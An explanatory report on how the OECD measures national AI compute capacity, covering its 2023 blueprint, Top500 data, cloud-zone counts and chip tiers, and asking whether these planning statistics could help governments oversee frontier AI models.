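# How the OECD measures national AI compute capacity, and whether its figures can serve AI oversight

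## What AI compute is and why the OECD began to measure it

AI compute is the specialised hardware and software that people use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Its core is chips, supported by the servers, memory, networks and programs that let thousands of chips work on one task. In late 2020 the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body in Paris) set up a group to help find out how much AI compute each country has. By then, about 80 countries had something like a national AI strategy, Karine Perset of the OECD told VentureBeat for *Why the OECD wants to calculate the AI compute needs of national governments* (2021). Perset added that some of them were making large investments with nothing to help them assess what they had or needed.

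### Training, inference and the machines behind them

Most AI systems now in use go through two stages that take a lot of computing. In training, a developer feeds data to a model, and a program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) until the outputs are good enough. In inference, the trained model uses those weights to produce an output from new input, such as a question or a photograph.

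A training run takes far more computing than any single inference. According to the OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023), this is because training repeats its calculations over many cycles and the machine must hold the training data in memory. Developers therefore tend to train on large central machines, while a phone can handle some inference. But inference happens every time someone uses the system, and over a model's lifetime it usually adds up to more computing than training, though how much more is hard to say. A large cloud company that asked for anonymity estimated for the OECD that its business customers spent 3 to 4.5% of their computing budgets on AI training and 4 to 4.5% on inference. The gap is narrow, but the estimate dates from 2022 or earlier, when far fewer people used chatbots.

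Training a neural network takes enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions, most of which can happen at the same time, so chips that calculate in parallel are much better suited to it than ordinary processors. These chips are called AI accelerators. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, a 2025 paper on the market for them, describes the main types. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed for video games, are by far the most common. Other types include chips that can be reprogrammed after manufacture and chips that do only one job but do it very efficiently, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). One estimate in the paper puts the American company Nvidia's share of the market for AI GPUs at more than 80%. Part of its lead comes from CUDA, the software that programmers use to run AI work on Nvidia's chips. Definitions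 of AI compute include software as well as hardware because even the fastest chip does only a fraction of the work it could without good software.

Accelerators mostly sit in data centres, which are buildings with the power, cooling and network connections to keep large numbers of servers running. Who operates the machines matters a great deal for anyone who wants to count them. In the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, a post from October 2025, the authors distinguish three kinds of facility:

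- Government-funded facilities, which mainly serve researchers. Japan's Fugaku and the American supercomputer Frontier are examples.
- Private clusters, which a company or other organisation runs for its own use.
- The public cloud, in which commercial providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing on demand to anyone who pays.

These categories overlap in practice. Google trains its own models and also rents out machines, and in December 2020 the state-owned oil company Saudi Aramco made a deal with Google Cloud that could bring AI cloud services to Saudi businesses. But public cloud providers have to show customers which chips they can rent and where, while owners of private clusters have no such reason to publish anything, and even government facilities often don't. This difference has shaped all the OECD's later counting.

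### Speed, work and stock

People use the word "compute" for at least three quantities, and much confusion follows from mixing them up.

The basic unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. A machine's speed is the number of these steps it can do per second, written FLOP/s. The work that goes into training a model is a total, measured in FLOP, just as distance is measured in kilometres and speed in kilometres per hour. A country's stock is measured in chips.

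Suppose a country has a stock of 10,000 accelerators, each of which sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s while training a model. Their combined speed is 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A developer who runs all of them for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds) does roughly 10²⁵ FLOP of work. With half the accelerators, the same work takes 60 days. Now suppose a hundred universities own a hundred accelerators each, and each university trains its own model for 30 days. The stock and the combined speed are the same, but no model gets more than about 10²³ FLOP, a hundredth of the single developer's total. So a national stock limits what one developer could do in a given time, but it is very weak evidence of what anyone has done.

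Even specialists sometimes confuse computing speed with the total amount of computing, partly because the abbreviation FLOPS can stand for the speed or for the plural of FLOP. In the blueprint, the OECD reports that the computing needed to train modern systems has grown by hundreds of thousands of times since 2012, and gives the unit as operations per second. But the calculation it cites, by the AI company OpenAI, is of the total amount of computing in the largest training runs, which had grown more than 300,000-fold. Speeds have grown much less. The fastest machine on the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers, did 1.75 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in November 2009 and about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ in November 2022, an increase of some 630 times over a longer period. The total computing in a training run can grow faster than machine speed because a developer can also use more chips at once and run them for longer.

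The OECD's 2025 paper on competition makes a similar jump. It moves from Moore's Law, a trend in the number of transistors on a chip, to "compute" that has doubled about every six months since 2010, a pace that no single chip has kept. Neither slip does much harm if the point is only that AI needs more and more computing. Either would do real harm in a rule that applies above a certain amount of computation, because a speed cannot show whether a model has crossed that threshold.

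The OECD's current statistics record whether a given type of chip is available for rent in a given place, but they measure none of the three quantities. According to the notes to the OECD's *AI compute* dataset, the data do not show how many chips there are, because providers do not disclose that number through the public channels from which the data come.

### How the OECD came to the subject

The OECD was founded in 1961 to stimulate economic progress and world trade. It had 37 member countries when the Global Government Forum published *OECD audits global capacity to support government AI* (2021), one of the first news reports on the compute project. Its strength is gathering statistics that let governments compare their economies. It also issues recommendations, which carry political weight but are not legally binding. It has no inspectors and cannot order a company to hand over data.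 VentureBeat noted in January 2021 that businesses could agree to share information about their machines but had no obligation to.

The experts who worked on compute had even less authority. They belonged to the OECD.AI Network of Experts (ONE AI), which first met in early 2020. The OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024) describe it as an informal network that advises a committee of national delegates. Governments nominate members, as do OECD bodies that represent business, trade unions, civil society and the internet's technical community. As a result, the group is well informed but depends on voluntary cooperation for its data.

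The political starting point was the OECD's AI Principles of May 2019, which more than 40 countries endorsed. Governments committed, among other things, to foster "a digital ecosystem for trustworthy AI", which the OECD says includes computing infrastructure. There was no agreed way to check how well any country was providing this. When the OECD set up the new group, it observed that policy makers had given data and algorithms a good deal of attention but had comparatively overlooked computing infrastructure.

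Keith Strier, an Nvidia vice president who had earlier advised governments on AI at the consulting firm Ernst and Young, was to lead the task force. Strier told VentureBeat that a head of government would want to know how much AI infrastructure the country has, how this compares with other countries' infrastructure, and whether it is enough. Jack Clark, who had until recently been OpenAI's policy director, compared compute to electricity and oil, saying that nobody could make policy about either without measuring it. Perset hoped for a single metric that economists could compare with income per head or inequality.

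The task force first planned to count data centres and supercomputers owned by government agencies, and then to add the "national AI clouds" that some states were building. It planned to leave out military computing, devices such as phones and cars, and the public cloud. By August, whether to exclude the public cloud was an open question. Strier (2021), in *OECD AI Compute Taskforce*, wrote that measuring it by country might be difficult because the service has no borders, but that some indication of how far countries relied on it could still help. Strier still excluded devices outside data centres, while citing a prediction that 80% of the world's AI compute would move there within a few years. The OECD eventually built its regular statistics on the public cloud because anyone could consult the providers' websites, whereas the other kinds of facility were not open in this way.

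The group began meeting in April 2021. Over the following year it held eight meetings, interviewed more than 25 experts and ran a survey. Perset had expected a first framework by the autumn of 2021. The OECD published that framework as the blueprint on 28 February 2023.

At that point the group had three co-chairs: Strier of Nvidia; Clark, by then a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic; and Tamsin Heath of the United Kingdom's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Celine Caira of the OECD led the drafting. Lennart Heim contributed as a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies how societies can manage AI's risks and benefits. People interested in overseeing AI and people with products to sell were thus both involved early on. Of the 61 names on the group's list of February 2023, 16 are listed under "Business", including employees of Amazon, Microsoft,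 Intel and IBM, and a chip company gains when governments conclude that they have too few chips. Nothing in the blueprint suggests that either interest captured the result. Its central questions are still the ones about planning that Strier put to a reporter in January 2021.

Strier's note calls the group the "AI Compute Taskforce". By the time of the blueprint, it was the Expert Group on AI Compute and Climate, and its task included the environmental impact of computing. It is now the Expert Group on AI Compute. The blueprint's link for the old group leads to the new one's page, the OECD's *AI Compute*, so they are the same body. The page gives neither a date nor a reason for the name change. An earlier version of the page, the OECD's *AI Compute and the Environment*, shows that "Climate" was still in the name after the OECD had begun to present its count of cloud locations. The earlier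 version also describes the group as gathering data on energy consumption, and the current one does not. These changes are weak evidence that the OECD narrowed the group's task, because the current page still opens with a line about environmental impact and the OECD plans to add energy data to its figures. The OECD's undated *Verena Weber* profile page complicates the history by listing the economist under an "Expert Group on AI Compute, Efficiency and Resilience".

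### What the figures might be for

A rough count can be good enough for planning. It is useful for a minister to know that no cloud provider offers advanced chips in the country, even without knowing how many there are in a neighbouring country. The OECD intended its figures for this kind of use, to help governments decide what to build, what to rent and who should get access.

Others see compute as a means of oversight. Large AI chips sit in buildings and draw a lot of power, which makes them easier to find than an algorithm or a dataset. Some governments have also written rules that apply once the computation used to train a model passes a set amount. The OECD came close to this view in October 2025, when it said that the location of compute matters partly because a government can enforce its standards on machines within its jurisdiction.

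Some critics doubt that compute is the right thing to measure. Better algorithms let developers get the same result with less computing, and the number of chips in a country does not show whether people use them to forecast the weather or to train a dangerous model.

The issue is whether statistics that the OECD designed for planners can help anyone oversee frontier models, the general-purpose systems that are among the most capable of their time. An overseer would need to know who is using the chips, for how long and for what.

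## The planning view: the 2023 blueprint for national compute capacity

A planner can begin with much less information than that. But according to the blueprint, governments lacked even a rough idea of what compute their countries already had when they were deciding whether to build supercomputers, rent time from Amazon or buy laptops for students.

When the OECD published the blueprint in February 2023, it stated in the online abstract that no country had data on its national AI compute capacity or a targeted plan for it. By the version of 12 June, the OECD had changed "data" to "sufficient data", which is easier to defend. Its database of AI policies then held over 800 initiatives from more than 69 countries and territories. Many governments were paying for research computing in general, but few AI plans included any attempt to find out how much AI compute the country had or needed.

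*Computing to win*, an article published by the American think tank Atlantic Council soon after the OECD set up its task force, had already warned that leaders assumed AI compute would be available when they needed it.

This is plausible, but the OECD gives no example of a strategy that failed because a government had miscounted its compute capacity. There is better evidence that shortages hurt particular projects. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) describes RETFound, a model that diagnoses eye diseases from scans. Researchers at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital trained it for a month on 8 to 16 Nvidia chips. Partly because they had so few chips, they shrank the images from 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 128 by 128.

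### A definition without a unit

The expert group found no standard definition of AI compute, so it wrote a working one. It defines AI compute as "one or more stacks of hardware and software" that support "specialised AI workloads and applications in an efficient manner". Nearly every word of this definition causes some difficulty when counting compute.

A stack is a set of layers that work together: chips, memory, storage, networks and the programs that run on them. A fast chip sits idle if the memory or network cannot supply data quickly enough, so two countries with the same number of chips can differ a lot in what they can do with them.

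"Specialised" separates AI compute from general-purpose computing. The line is hard to draw in practice, since the same supercomputer can model the climate one week and train a neural network the next. Two estimates in the blueprint show how large the error could be in either direction. Google put machine learning at less than 15% of its total energy use in 2019–21, so counting all of its machines as AI compute would have overstated the amount several times over. But the anonymous cloud company that gave the OECD its figures on training and inference estimated that about 40% of its customers' AI spending went on machines with ordinary processors, which a count of accelerators alone would have missed.

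The definition covers workloads ranging from a student's experiment on a laptop to a training run on a very large cluster. "Efficient" refers to running time and energy use, but the OECD doesn't set how efficient a machine must be to count. The definition is therefore good for explaining to a minister what AI compute involves, but much less useful to a statistician deciding which machines to count.

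The OECD defines national AI compute capacity even more broadly, as all the resources that can support AI in pursuit of a country's policy goals. This definition leaves open whether machines a country rents abroad count.

Perset had hoped for a single metric, but the group concluded that an "all-encompassing unit of AI compute" had not been possible, because the stacks come in too many configurations. A machine's speed in FLOP/s, an obvious candidate, depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. A chip built for short numbers can do many more operations per second with them. Scientific simulations often need long, precise numbers, while AI developers, according to DSIT, prefer 16 or 32 bits in training and commonly use 8 or even 4 in inference.

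A supercomputer's rank depends on the test used. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer, became the world's fastest listed machine in June 2026, at 2.198 exaflop/s (an exaflop/s is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s) on the standard test. On another test, which lets machines use shorter numbers for part of the work, it reached 7.92 exaflop/s and came fourth. The small gain suggests that LineShine has no AI accelerators. Neither test fully measures memory, networks or software.

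### How the blueprint works

The blueprint is a long list of questions for officials to work through, with no formula or target. It starts with the three that Strier had raised in 2021: how much compute the country has, how much it needs and how it compares with other countries. Finding out what a country has is mostly stocktaking. What it needs depends on what the government wants AI for, and comparisons are valid only if other governments count in the same way.

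The OECD then sorts the detailed questions under capacity, effectiveness and resilience.

Measurement falls under the capacity part of the blueprint. Officials start with current supply, asking how much general-purpose computing could also be used for AI, how much of the total is in data centres, in the cloud or in devices such as phones, and who provides it. They also separate what exists from what is available, because a newcomer can't use a fully booked supercomputer. On the demand side, they ask which firms, universities and public bodies use AI compute, for which applications, and whether for training or inference.

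Officials then try to estimate future supply and demand, but the blueprint gives them little guidance. For supply, the OECD suggests asking technologists about coming advances in hardware and networks, and what skills these will require. For demand, it offers only two questions: which emerging sectors might need a lot of compute, and how demand might change for different types of AI. The responsible OECD committee approved the text on 23 December 2022, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT, so it is hard to blame the OECD for not foreseeing what followed. Finally, officials monitor capacity by repeating the count and checking how many of their machines are becoming obsolete.

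Effectiveness concerns whether people can use the machines well. The OECD divides it into people, policy, innovation and access. A country may have an excellent cluster but too few engineers to run it, or rules that keep small companies from using it. One suggestion is to subsidise powerful laptops for students and researchers, which would add very little to a national total but could widen access considerably.

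Under resilience, officials ask where the machines are, who owns them, and whether the country could still get chips and electricity after a shock. This heading also covers sustainability, the subject of a separate 2022 OECD report.

The right answers depend on the country. In one of the OECD's two sample profiles, an emerging economy has good telecommunications but few data centres and a low level of technical education. Its officials might first look at how to use compute located abroad and how to train people. In the other, an advanced economy with large data centres might check whether local businesses have access to them. The OECD does not say how much compute either country should have.

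The blueprint distinguishes two kinds of policy. A government "scales up" when it invests in a few large systems, which can train the biggest models and may lead to breakthroughs in a field such as medicine. It "scales out" when it pays for many smaller systems so that more people can learn, experiment and apply AI across the economy. The governments of Thailand and Indonesia have tended to scale out by supporting small clusters in universities. RETFound's developers would probably have gained from either policy, since a few dozen more chips would have helped them greatly.

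Scaling up and scaling out can produce the same national total. In the previous section's example, the single developer with 10,000 accelerators is scaling up, while the hundred universities with a hundred each are scaling out. For a planner, the choice depends on whether breakthroughs or access matter more. Someone who oversees frontier models would care almost entirely about the large systems, so a national total that does not separate the two is of little use for oversight.

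### The candidate indicators

In an annex, the OECD proposes indicators that could answer the blueprint's questions. It describes them as "under discussion", and some did not yet exist. They fall into eight groups: high-performance computing clusters, the compute demand of AI systems, skills, commercial cloud providers, national AI plans, public spending, private spending and supply chains. The OECD chose them all for planners. The table lists some of them, with a judgement on whether each would also help a regulator of frontier models.

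| Candidate indicator | Use to a planner | Use to a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation of clusters for AI | Decide whether to build more or fill existing machines | High for a single cluster: long, heavy use may point to a large training run |
| Number of data centres and their ownership | Judge dependence on private or foreign owners | High, if it includes names: a regulator must know whom to ask |
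| Compute for training and for inference | Choose suitable machines | High for a single model, because thresholds for training compute concern one model's total |
| Sector of those who create the most advanced systems | See whether universities are falling behind companies | Some, but "private sector" is not the name of a company |
| Power consumption of clusters | Plan the electricity grid | Some: a very large cluster is hard to run without a lot of power |
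| Price of renting AI compute | See who can afford it | Little |
| Graduates in relevant subjects | Plan training | Very little |
| Mentions of compute in national AI plans | Gauge political attention | None |

The two uses therefore do overlap somewhat. But the OECD wants most of these figures as national totals or averages, and averaging hides what a regulator would look for. Suppose a country has 100 clusters of equal size, each busy 60% of the time. If one of them starts a large training run and goes to 100%, national utilisation rises from 60% to 60.4%, a change no one would notice.

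Planners and regulators would also collect the data differently. A planner can work with a voluntary sample and a yearly update, but a regulator needs data from every large operator, especially those reluctant to provide it.

### Counting supercomputers

The OECD also reviewed 13 existing sources to see whether any could serve in the meantime. None gave AI compute by country. The closest was the Top500, which has appeared twice a year since 1993. It ranks supercomputers by their speed on Linpack, a test of solving a large set of linear equations.

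On the November 2022 list, 34 economies had at least one system. China had 162 of the 500 systems (32%) and the United States had 127 (25%). But when the OECD added up the systems' speeds, the United States had 44% of the total and China 11%, so the average American system was about five times as fast as the average Chinese one. Japan, with only 31 systems, had 13% of the total speed, also more than China.

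Adding up the speeds of a country's supercomputers is better than counting the machines, but the sum also misleads, because a single job cannot run across several supercomputers. The OECD points this out in a note to its chart. Elsewhere it suggests sorting machines into performance classes and counting how many a country has in each. This is less precise than a sum, but it shows whether the country has any large machines.

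Participation is voluntary, which may be the bigger problem. By June 2026, the United States had 162 systems on the list and China had 30, according to the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026). The list probably omits many supercomputers that China still runs. The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* (2024), a cross-country comparison by the British policy institute, attributes the uncertainty about China's position to the country's refusal to declare new machines.

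LineShine first appeared on that same June list, at number one. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) gives the combined speed of all 500 systems as 18.74 exaflop/s, so this one machine accounts for almost 12% of the total. China's share rose by that much when one operator decided to take part. Some operators outside China do not take part either. The Next Platform (2025), a trade publication, calls the list an important dataset but warns that it by no means covers the whole supercomputing market.

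The list is also a poor guide to AI compute in particular. In June 2026, 277 of the 500 systems on TOP500 had accelerators and the other 223 did not. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025) uses TOP500 data to study inequality between countries, but notes that the divide is even starker for AI systems. It cites an estimate that in April 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15%. Private-sector AI supercomputers were outpacing those of universities and governments.

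The November 2026 list had only 27 new systems, which TOP500 (2026) describes as the lowest number ever recorded. Companies were spending heavily on AI data centres at the time, so it is more likely that they did not enter their machines than that AI compute growth had slowed.

These weaknesses also affect other rankings that use Top500 data. The Global AI Index and the Government AI Readiness Index, which the OECD also reviewed, both used the Top500 in their infrastructure scores.

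### What owners know and what they will tell

If existing lists are inadequate, the alternative is to ask the people who run the machines. The expert group tried this in March and April 2022 with an online survey for people who knew something about AI compute. Of the 118 responses, 37% came from the private sector, 30% from academia, 20% from government and the rest from other organisations. Almost two thirds of respondents were at organisations with more than 250 people.

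Seventy-eight people answered the question on whether they or their organisation measured how much AI compute they had. Of these, 27% (about 21 people) said they had metrics and tools in place, 22% used some metrics irregularly, 31% had none and 20% did not know.

The survey is a weak basis for any general claim. The respondents were not a random sample, and only about six came from Asia and two or three from Africa. Forty people did not answer the question, and if none of them measured their compute, the share who did falls to 18%. The main text of the blueprint describes the 118 responses as complete, but the annex calls them "partially or fully completed", and the annex must be right. People with an interest in AI compute are more likely than others to measure it, so the survey probably overstates the share among all organisations that use AI. A statistical office cannot collect compute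 figures from organisations that don't have them.

Of the 77 respondents, 52% had trouble getting enough AI compute. But when the group asked about the main barriers, 44% named cost, 20% expertise and only 13% availability. If these answers are at all typical, a count of machines would miss the most common barriers, which supports the OECD's decision to consider effectiveness as well as capacity.

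Some owners know how much compute they have but prefer not to disclose it. The OECD acknowledges that a handful of hardware, software and cloud companies dominate the market, and that some of them regard figures on national supply and on customers as commercially sensitive. The cloud company that asked for anonymity is one example. The OECD expects the same difficulty with several of its own indicators, including the capacity of private clouds. This is a serious problem for oversight, because the companies that train frontier models are among those with the most to keep private.

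The other gaps the OECD lists are easier to fix in principle. Most data covered training, with much less on inference. National figures rarely separated AI from other computing. The international classification of occupations did not distinguish AI compute specialists from other software and IT workers, so the number of skilled staff was hard to compare. The OECD also left out the computing needed to clean and prepare data, and considered mainly machine learning.

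The blueprint called for companies, governments, statistical offices, universities and the OECD to work together on common standards, but it gave nobody a duty to report. The OECD's next step was to count the places where companies rent out AI chips, which the companies already advertise. It did this in *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, by Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues. A summary on The Living Library, a website that reposts research on governance, presents the count as a way to put the blueprint's framework into practice.

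### National plans in 2025 and 2026

The UK has come closest to putting the blueprint into practice. In July 2025 the government published a Compute Roadmap, and the evidence annex by DSIT sets out present supply and demand, projections of both to 2035, and the gap between them. This nearly matches the blueprint's framework for capacity. DSIT also partly answers the question about other countries, as it expects the UK's share of the world's data centre capacity to fall from 3% in 2024 to 1.5% in 2030.

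But DSIT cites the blueprint only once, to support the point that people need skills and training to use AI compute well. The figures come from a model by the consulting firm McKinsey, which relied on industry data, expert interviews and internal estimates. For supercomputers, McKinsey took its baseline from the Top500. Another government could copy the general approach but could not easily reproduce the numbers.

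DSIT measures compute in gigawatts (GW) of "IT load", the electrical power the computing equipment needs. In 2024 the UK had about 330 data centres with a total load of 1.8 GW, a third of it for AI. McKinsey expects supply of 3.3 GW and demand of between 5.1 and 8.5 GW in 2030. The headline warning of a gap of up to 5 GW is based on the highest demand forecast. In the case McKinsey thinks most likely, demand is 6.3 GW and the gap is 3 GW.

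Power is a useful unit because grid operators already measure it and it covers every kind of chip. But it is a poor guide to how much calculation a country can do. In the annex, DSIT equates 0.2 GW of public-sector demand with 420 exaflop/s, or 2,100 billion operations per second per watt. For the UK's two existing public AI supercomputers, Isambard-AI and Dawn, it uses 69 billion, about a thirtieth as much. The difference probably comes mostly from the number of bits in each calculation, which DSIT does not give for the 420 exaflop/s figure. DSIT also uses "exaFLOPs" for both the speed of machines and the total work of training a model, so readers have to tell from context which it means.

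Other national targets use different units. The *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database, describes a British commitment to make public AI computing at least 20 times larger by 2030. Computer Weekly's *UK government plans to ramp up sovereign computer capacity* gives the goal as 420 exaflops. Canada states its plan mainly in money. The database entry for the *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* (2026) lists 2 billion Canadian dollars over five years for private investment, public supercomputers and a fund to help users pay for access. ISED's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy*, the Canadian industry department's own page, adds that up to $200 million of public money will expand existing machines in the near term. DSIT describes France's effort as €109 billion of investment and India's as $1.3 billion.

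The amount a government spends shows how much it cares about compute, but not how much compute it will get, since prices and chips change quickly, or how much the country already had. Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* reports that Canada's strategy of June 2026 warns that much of the country's compute lies abroad and that its researchers train models on foreign cloud platforms. The word "much" is too vague to serve as a measurement. Australia may come closer to one, since CRN Australia's *New National AI Plan wants to build a “world-class AI ecosystem”* lists "mapping compute" among the work the government has already begun.

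Outside government, the Tony Blair Institute compared 67 countries in 2024, using indicators that included growth in servers, demand for AI skills and the availability of clean energy. This resembles the blueprint's mix of capacity, effectiveness and resilience, but it measures how well placed a country is rather than how many machines it has. The institute also dropped seven indicators and added four after its first edition in 2023, which makes it harder to compare a country's results from one year to the next.

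The UK figures are the most detailed of these, but even they are of limited use for overseeing frontier models. DSIT's estimate of the 2030 gap excludes any significant growth in frontier training in the UK, which would add to the gap.

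## How the OECD counts compute: cloud locations, chip tiers and the OECD.AI Index

The UK's figures come from a consulting firm's model that other governments could not easily rerun. For its own statistics, the OECD instead maps where companies rent out AI chips. Anyone can check this map, but it does not measure the quantity of compute. Lehdonvirta and colleagues published the method in October 2025. The OECD has since automated the work and changed the unit it counts, so its older and newer figures measure slightly different things.

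### Why the count covers only the public cloud

The practical reason for counting public cloud compute was that providers advertise their machines, while owners of private clusters usually don't. In its summary of the paper, the OECD gives two other reasons. Small companies, universities and public agencies can all use the public cloud, and it is central to building and running generative AI.

The point about access is a good one for planners. A university group that needs a few chips for several weeks cannot use the machines Google keeps for itself, but it can rent chips from Google Cloud if it has the money. The point about generative AI holds better for running models than for building them. Companies that train the largest models mostly use their own clusters or ones a cloud provider has reserved for them, and neither kind appears in a public catalogue. The count also omits government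 machines, so LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy, two of Europe's largest public supercomputers, add nothing to their countries' totals.

Legal control is one reason to record where cloud machines are, even though customers can rent them from abroad. The OECD adds that a nearby data centre reduces latency (the delay between a request and the reply) and can bring jobs and investment.

Latency is a reason to want inference done in or near the country. It matters very little for training, which takes weeks, so a delay of a tenth of a second is negligible. The economic argument applies almost as well to a data centre full of ordinary servers as to one full of accelerators. So of the OECD's reasons for recording location, legal control, which is an oversight concern, gives a government the most cause to ask about training chips in particular.

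The OECD also warns against treating the results as a definitive measure of success. A government may sensibly build its own supercomputer, make a deal with a cloud provider, or join its neighbours in sharing machines in another country. A small country that rents all its compute from a neighbouring country would score poorly in the count, even though renting might be the right decision.

### Counting cloud regions

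The October 2025 method covers nine large providers, which together receive over 70% of the world's spending on public cloud. Analysts list each provider's cloud regions, the geographic areas in which it offers services, using its website and the menus customers see when they rent a machine. For each region, they note which types of AI accelerator are available. They then count the regions in each country and sort countries into those that host chips suitable for training, those whose chips are suitable only for inference, and those that host neither.

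The 70% is a share of all spending on the public cloud, including storage, databases and the hosting of ordinary websites. It does not measure the share of the world's AI chips, or even of the AI chips available to rent.

The researchers tested the method in 2023 on six providers. They found 187 cloud regions in 39 economies, with 101 of the regions in OECD member countries. Thirteen of the OECD's 38 members hosted chips capable of training advanced models, and four more hosted chips that could run such models but not train large ones. The other 21 had no public cloud AI compute from these six providers.

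This was progress for planners, since more than half of the OECD's members could now learn that none of the biggest providers rented out AI chips on their territory. But the categories are coarse, because a country needs only one cloud region with suitable chips to be among the 13, however many users that region serves.

Before this kind of census became a planning tool, Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, three of the paper's five authors, used it in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, a 2024 study of governing AI through the machines on a state's territory. They divided the world into a Compute North, whose countries host chips suited to developing AI, a Compute South, whose chips are more useful for running it, and a Compute Desert, with no public cloud AI compute. They argued that a state that hosts such machines is likely to be better placed to impose its rules on AI systems than one that does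 not.

In those terms, the pilot put 13 OECD members in the North, 4 in the South and 21 in the Desert. Most OECD members are rich, so many of the countries in the Desert must be too.

The researchers who designed the census were interested in regulation from the start, which complicates the idea that the OECD's figures are purely for planners. The census can support the first step of their argument by showing which governments have any training chips within reach, but not how much those governments could do with that position, which also depends on the number of chips and who controls them. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, their later study of the same nine providers, therefore adds the nationality of the companies that own the data centres and of those that supply the chips.

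Counting cloud regions also makes compute look more evenly spread than it is. OODA Loop's *From Cloud to Country*, a trade-press article, reports from the OECD's 2025 work that the United States and China host nearly half of all AI-ready cloud regions. Bianchini and colleagues cite an estimate that the same two countries had about 90% of the world's AI supercomputing power in April 2025. The two figures cannot be compared exactly because the second includes private clusters. Still, much of the difference probably arises because each region counts once regardless of size, so a region in a small country counts as much as one in Virginia.

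### What the OECD counts now

The OECD has since replaced the visits to websites with software. According to its current notes, a program queries each provider's application programming interface (API), through which other programs can request details of the provider's services. It retrieves the provider's list of locations, then the "instances" available in each, then the specifications of every instance. An instance is a fixed bundle of processor, memory and sometimes AI chips that a customer rents as one machine. Some providers require an account or a key, but the OECD gets no privileged access, so a regulator or a student could repeat the exercise.

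The OECD has also changed the unit it counts, and now uses availability zones, the smallest locations a customer can choose through the API. A cloud region contains one or more zones, and each zone may contain one or more data centres.

| | Pilot of 2023 | Working paper of October 2025 | Current data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers | Six | Nine | Seven |
| Unit | Cloud region | Cloud region | Availability zone |
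| Source | Websites and customer menus | Websites and customer menus | Automated queries |
| Main classes | Training, inference only, none | Training, inference only, none | Four chip tiers, plus "no GPU" |

Suppose a region has three zones and a provider offers training chips in only one of them. Under the older method, the country had one region with training chips, while under the current, more accurate method it has one zone with training chips and two without. However, comparing the pilot's 187 regions with a current count of zones does not measure growth. The OECD's own pages are inconsistent about the method, because its expert group's page still describes a count of regions.

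Zones also vary in size because each provider decides how to divide up its service. A zone may be a single building or a group of them. Two providers can also rent space in the same building, which the OECD then counts twice because it adds up zones across providers. These problems don't matter much for learning whether a country has any AI chips for rent, but they matter a good deal for ranking countries by their number of zones.

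A listing also doesn't guarantee that a customer can use the chip. A cloud provider can list a chip in a zone even when all the chips of that type there are in use, or when it limits how many a new customer can rent. The data also leave out price, although cost was a much more common barrier than availability in the OECD's 2022 survey.

### Four tiers of chips

The OECD grades each chip by the kinds of AI work it can support, including fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further on new data so that it does a particular job better, and it takes much less computing than training a model from scratch.

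| Tier | Suitable for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training, fine-tuning and inference | Nvidia A40, A100, H100 and B300; AMD MI300X; AWS Trainium2; Google TPU v5p |
| 2 | Fine-tuning and inference | Nvidia A30, V100 and L4 |
| 3 | Inference | Nvidia T4; AWS Inferentia2 |
| 4 | No AI work | Nvidia P100 and M60 |

The OECD calls these "GPU tiers", although the list includes Google's TPUs and other non-GPU chips. To set the tiers, it drew on each chip's documented capabilities and on expert advice, and it gives no numerical cut-off.

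Tier 1 includes chips that can train a model, but their speeds vary widely. Nvidia rates the A40, a 2020 chip designed largely for graphics work, at about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. It rates the B300, one of the newest chips on the list, at roughly 2.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about 15 times as fast.

The boundary between Tier 1 and Tier 2 is much finer. The A40 is in Tier 1 and the A30 is in Tier 2, even though the A30's rated speed, about 1.65 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, is slightly higher. This is probably because the A40 has 48 gigabytes of memory and the A30 has 24, and training a large model takes a lot of memory. Every Nvidia chip in Tier 1 has at least 40 gigabytes, and none in Tier 2 has more than 32. That is a reasonable dividing line, but it means the tiers do not rank chips by speed.

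The tiers also don't reflect what a chip could do in the past. OpenAI trained GPT-3, the 2020 model that the first ChatGPT descended from, on V100s, which the OECD now considers unsuitable for training. The Google researchers who invented the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, trained their best version in 2017 on eight P100s, which the OECD places in Tier 4, "not capable of AI workloads".

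The tiers are wrong if taken literally, because a V100 can still train a model. They make sense only as a judgement about which chips developers would use for present-day models, and that judgement has to change as models grow. If the OECD moves the A40 down a tier in a few years, some countries may lose their training-capable status even though they have as many chips as before. If it leaves the A40 where it is, the "capable of training" label will become a poorer guide to whether a country can train current models.

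The list also puts Google's TPU v3 in both Tier 1 and Tier 2, apparently by mistake, so a zone whose best chip is a TPU v3 could get either grade.

Another Tier 1 chip, the A800, is a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China after the American export controls of 2022. It calculates as fast as the A100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. This hardly affects someone who rents one chip, but it matters a lot for training a frontier model, where thousands of chips work together. The tiers describe chips individually, so they don't show how well the chips work together.

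In November 2026, the OECD (2026) began the summary of its *Digital Economy and Society Outlook 2026* by describing "rapid advances" in AI compute that were "reshaping the technology frontier". Such advances happen almost entirely within Tier 1, the top grade, which has no upper limit. A zone already in Tier 1 therefore keeps the same grade when it adds faster chips.
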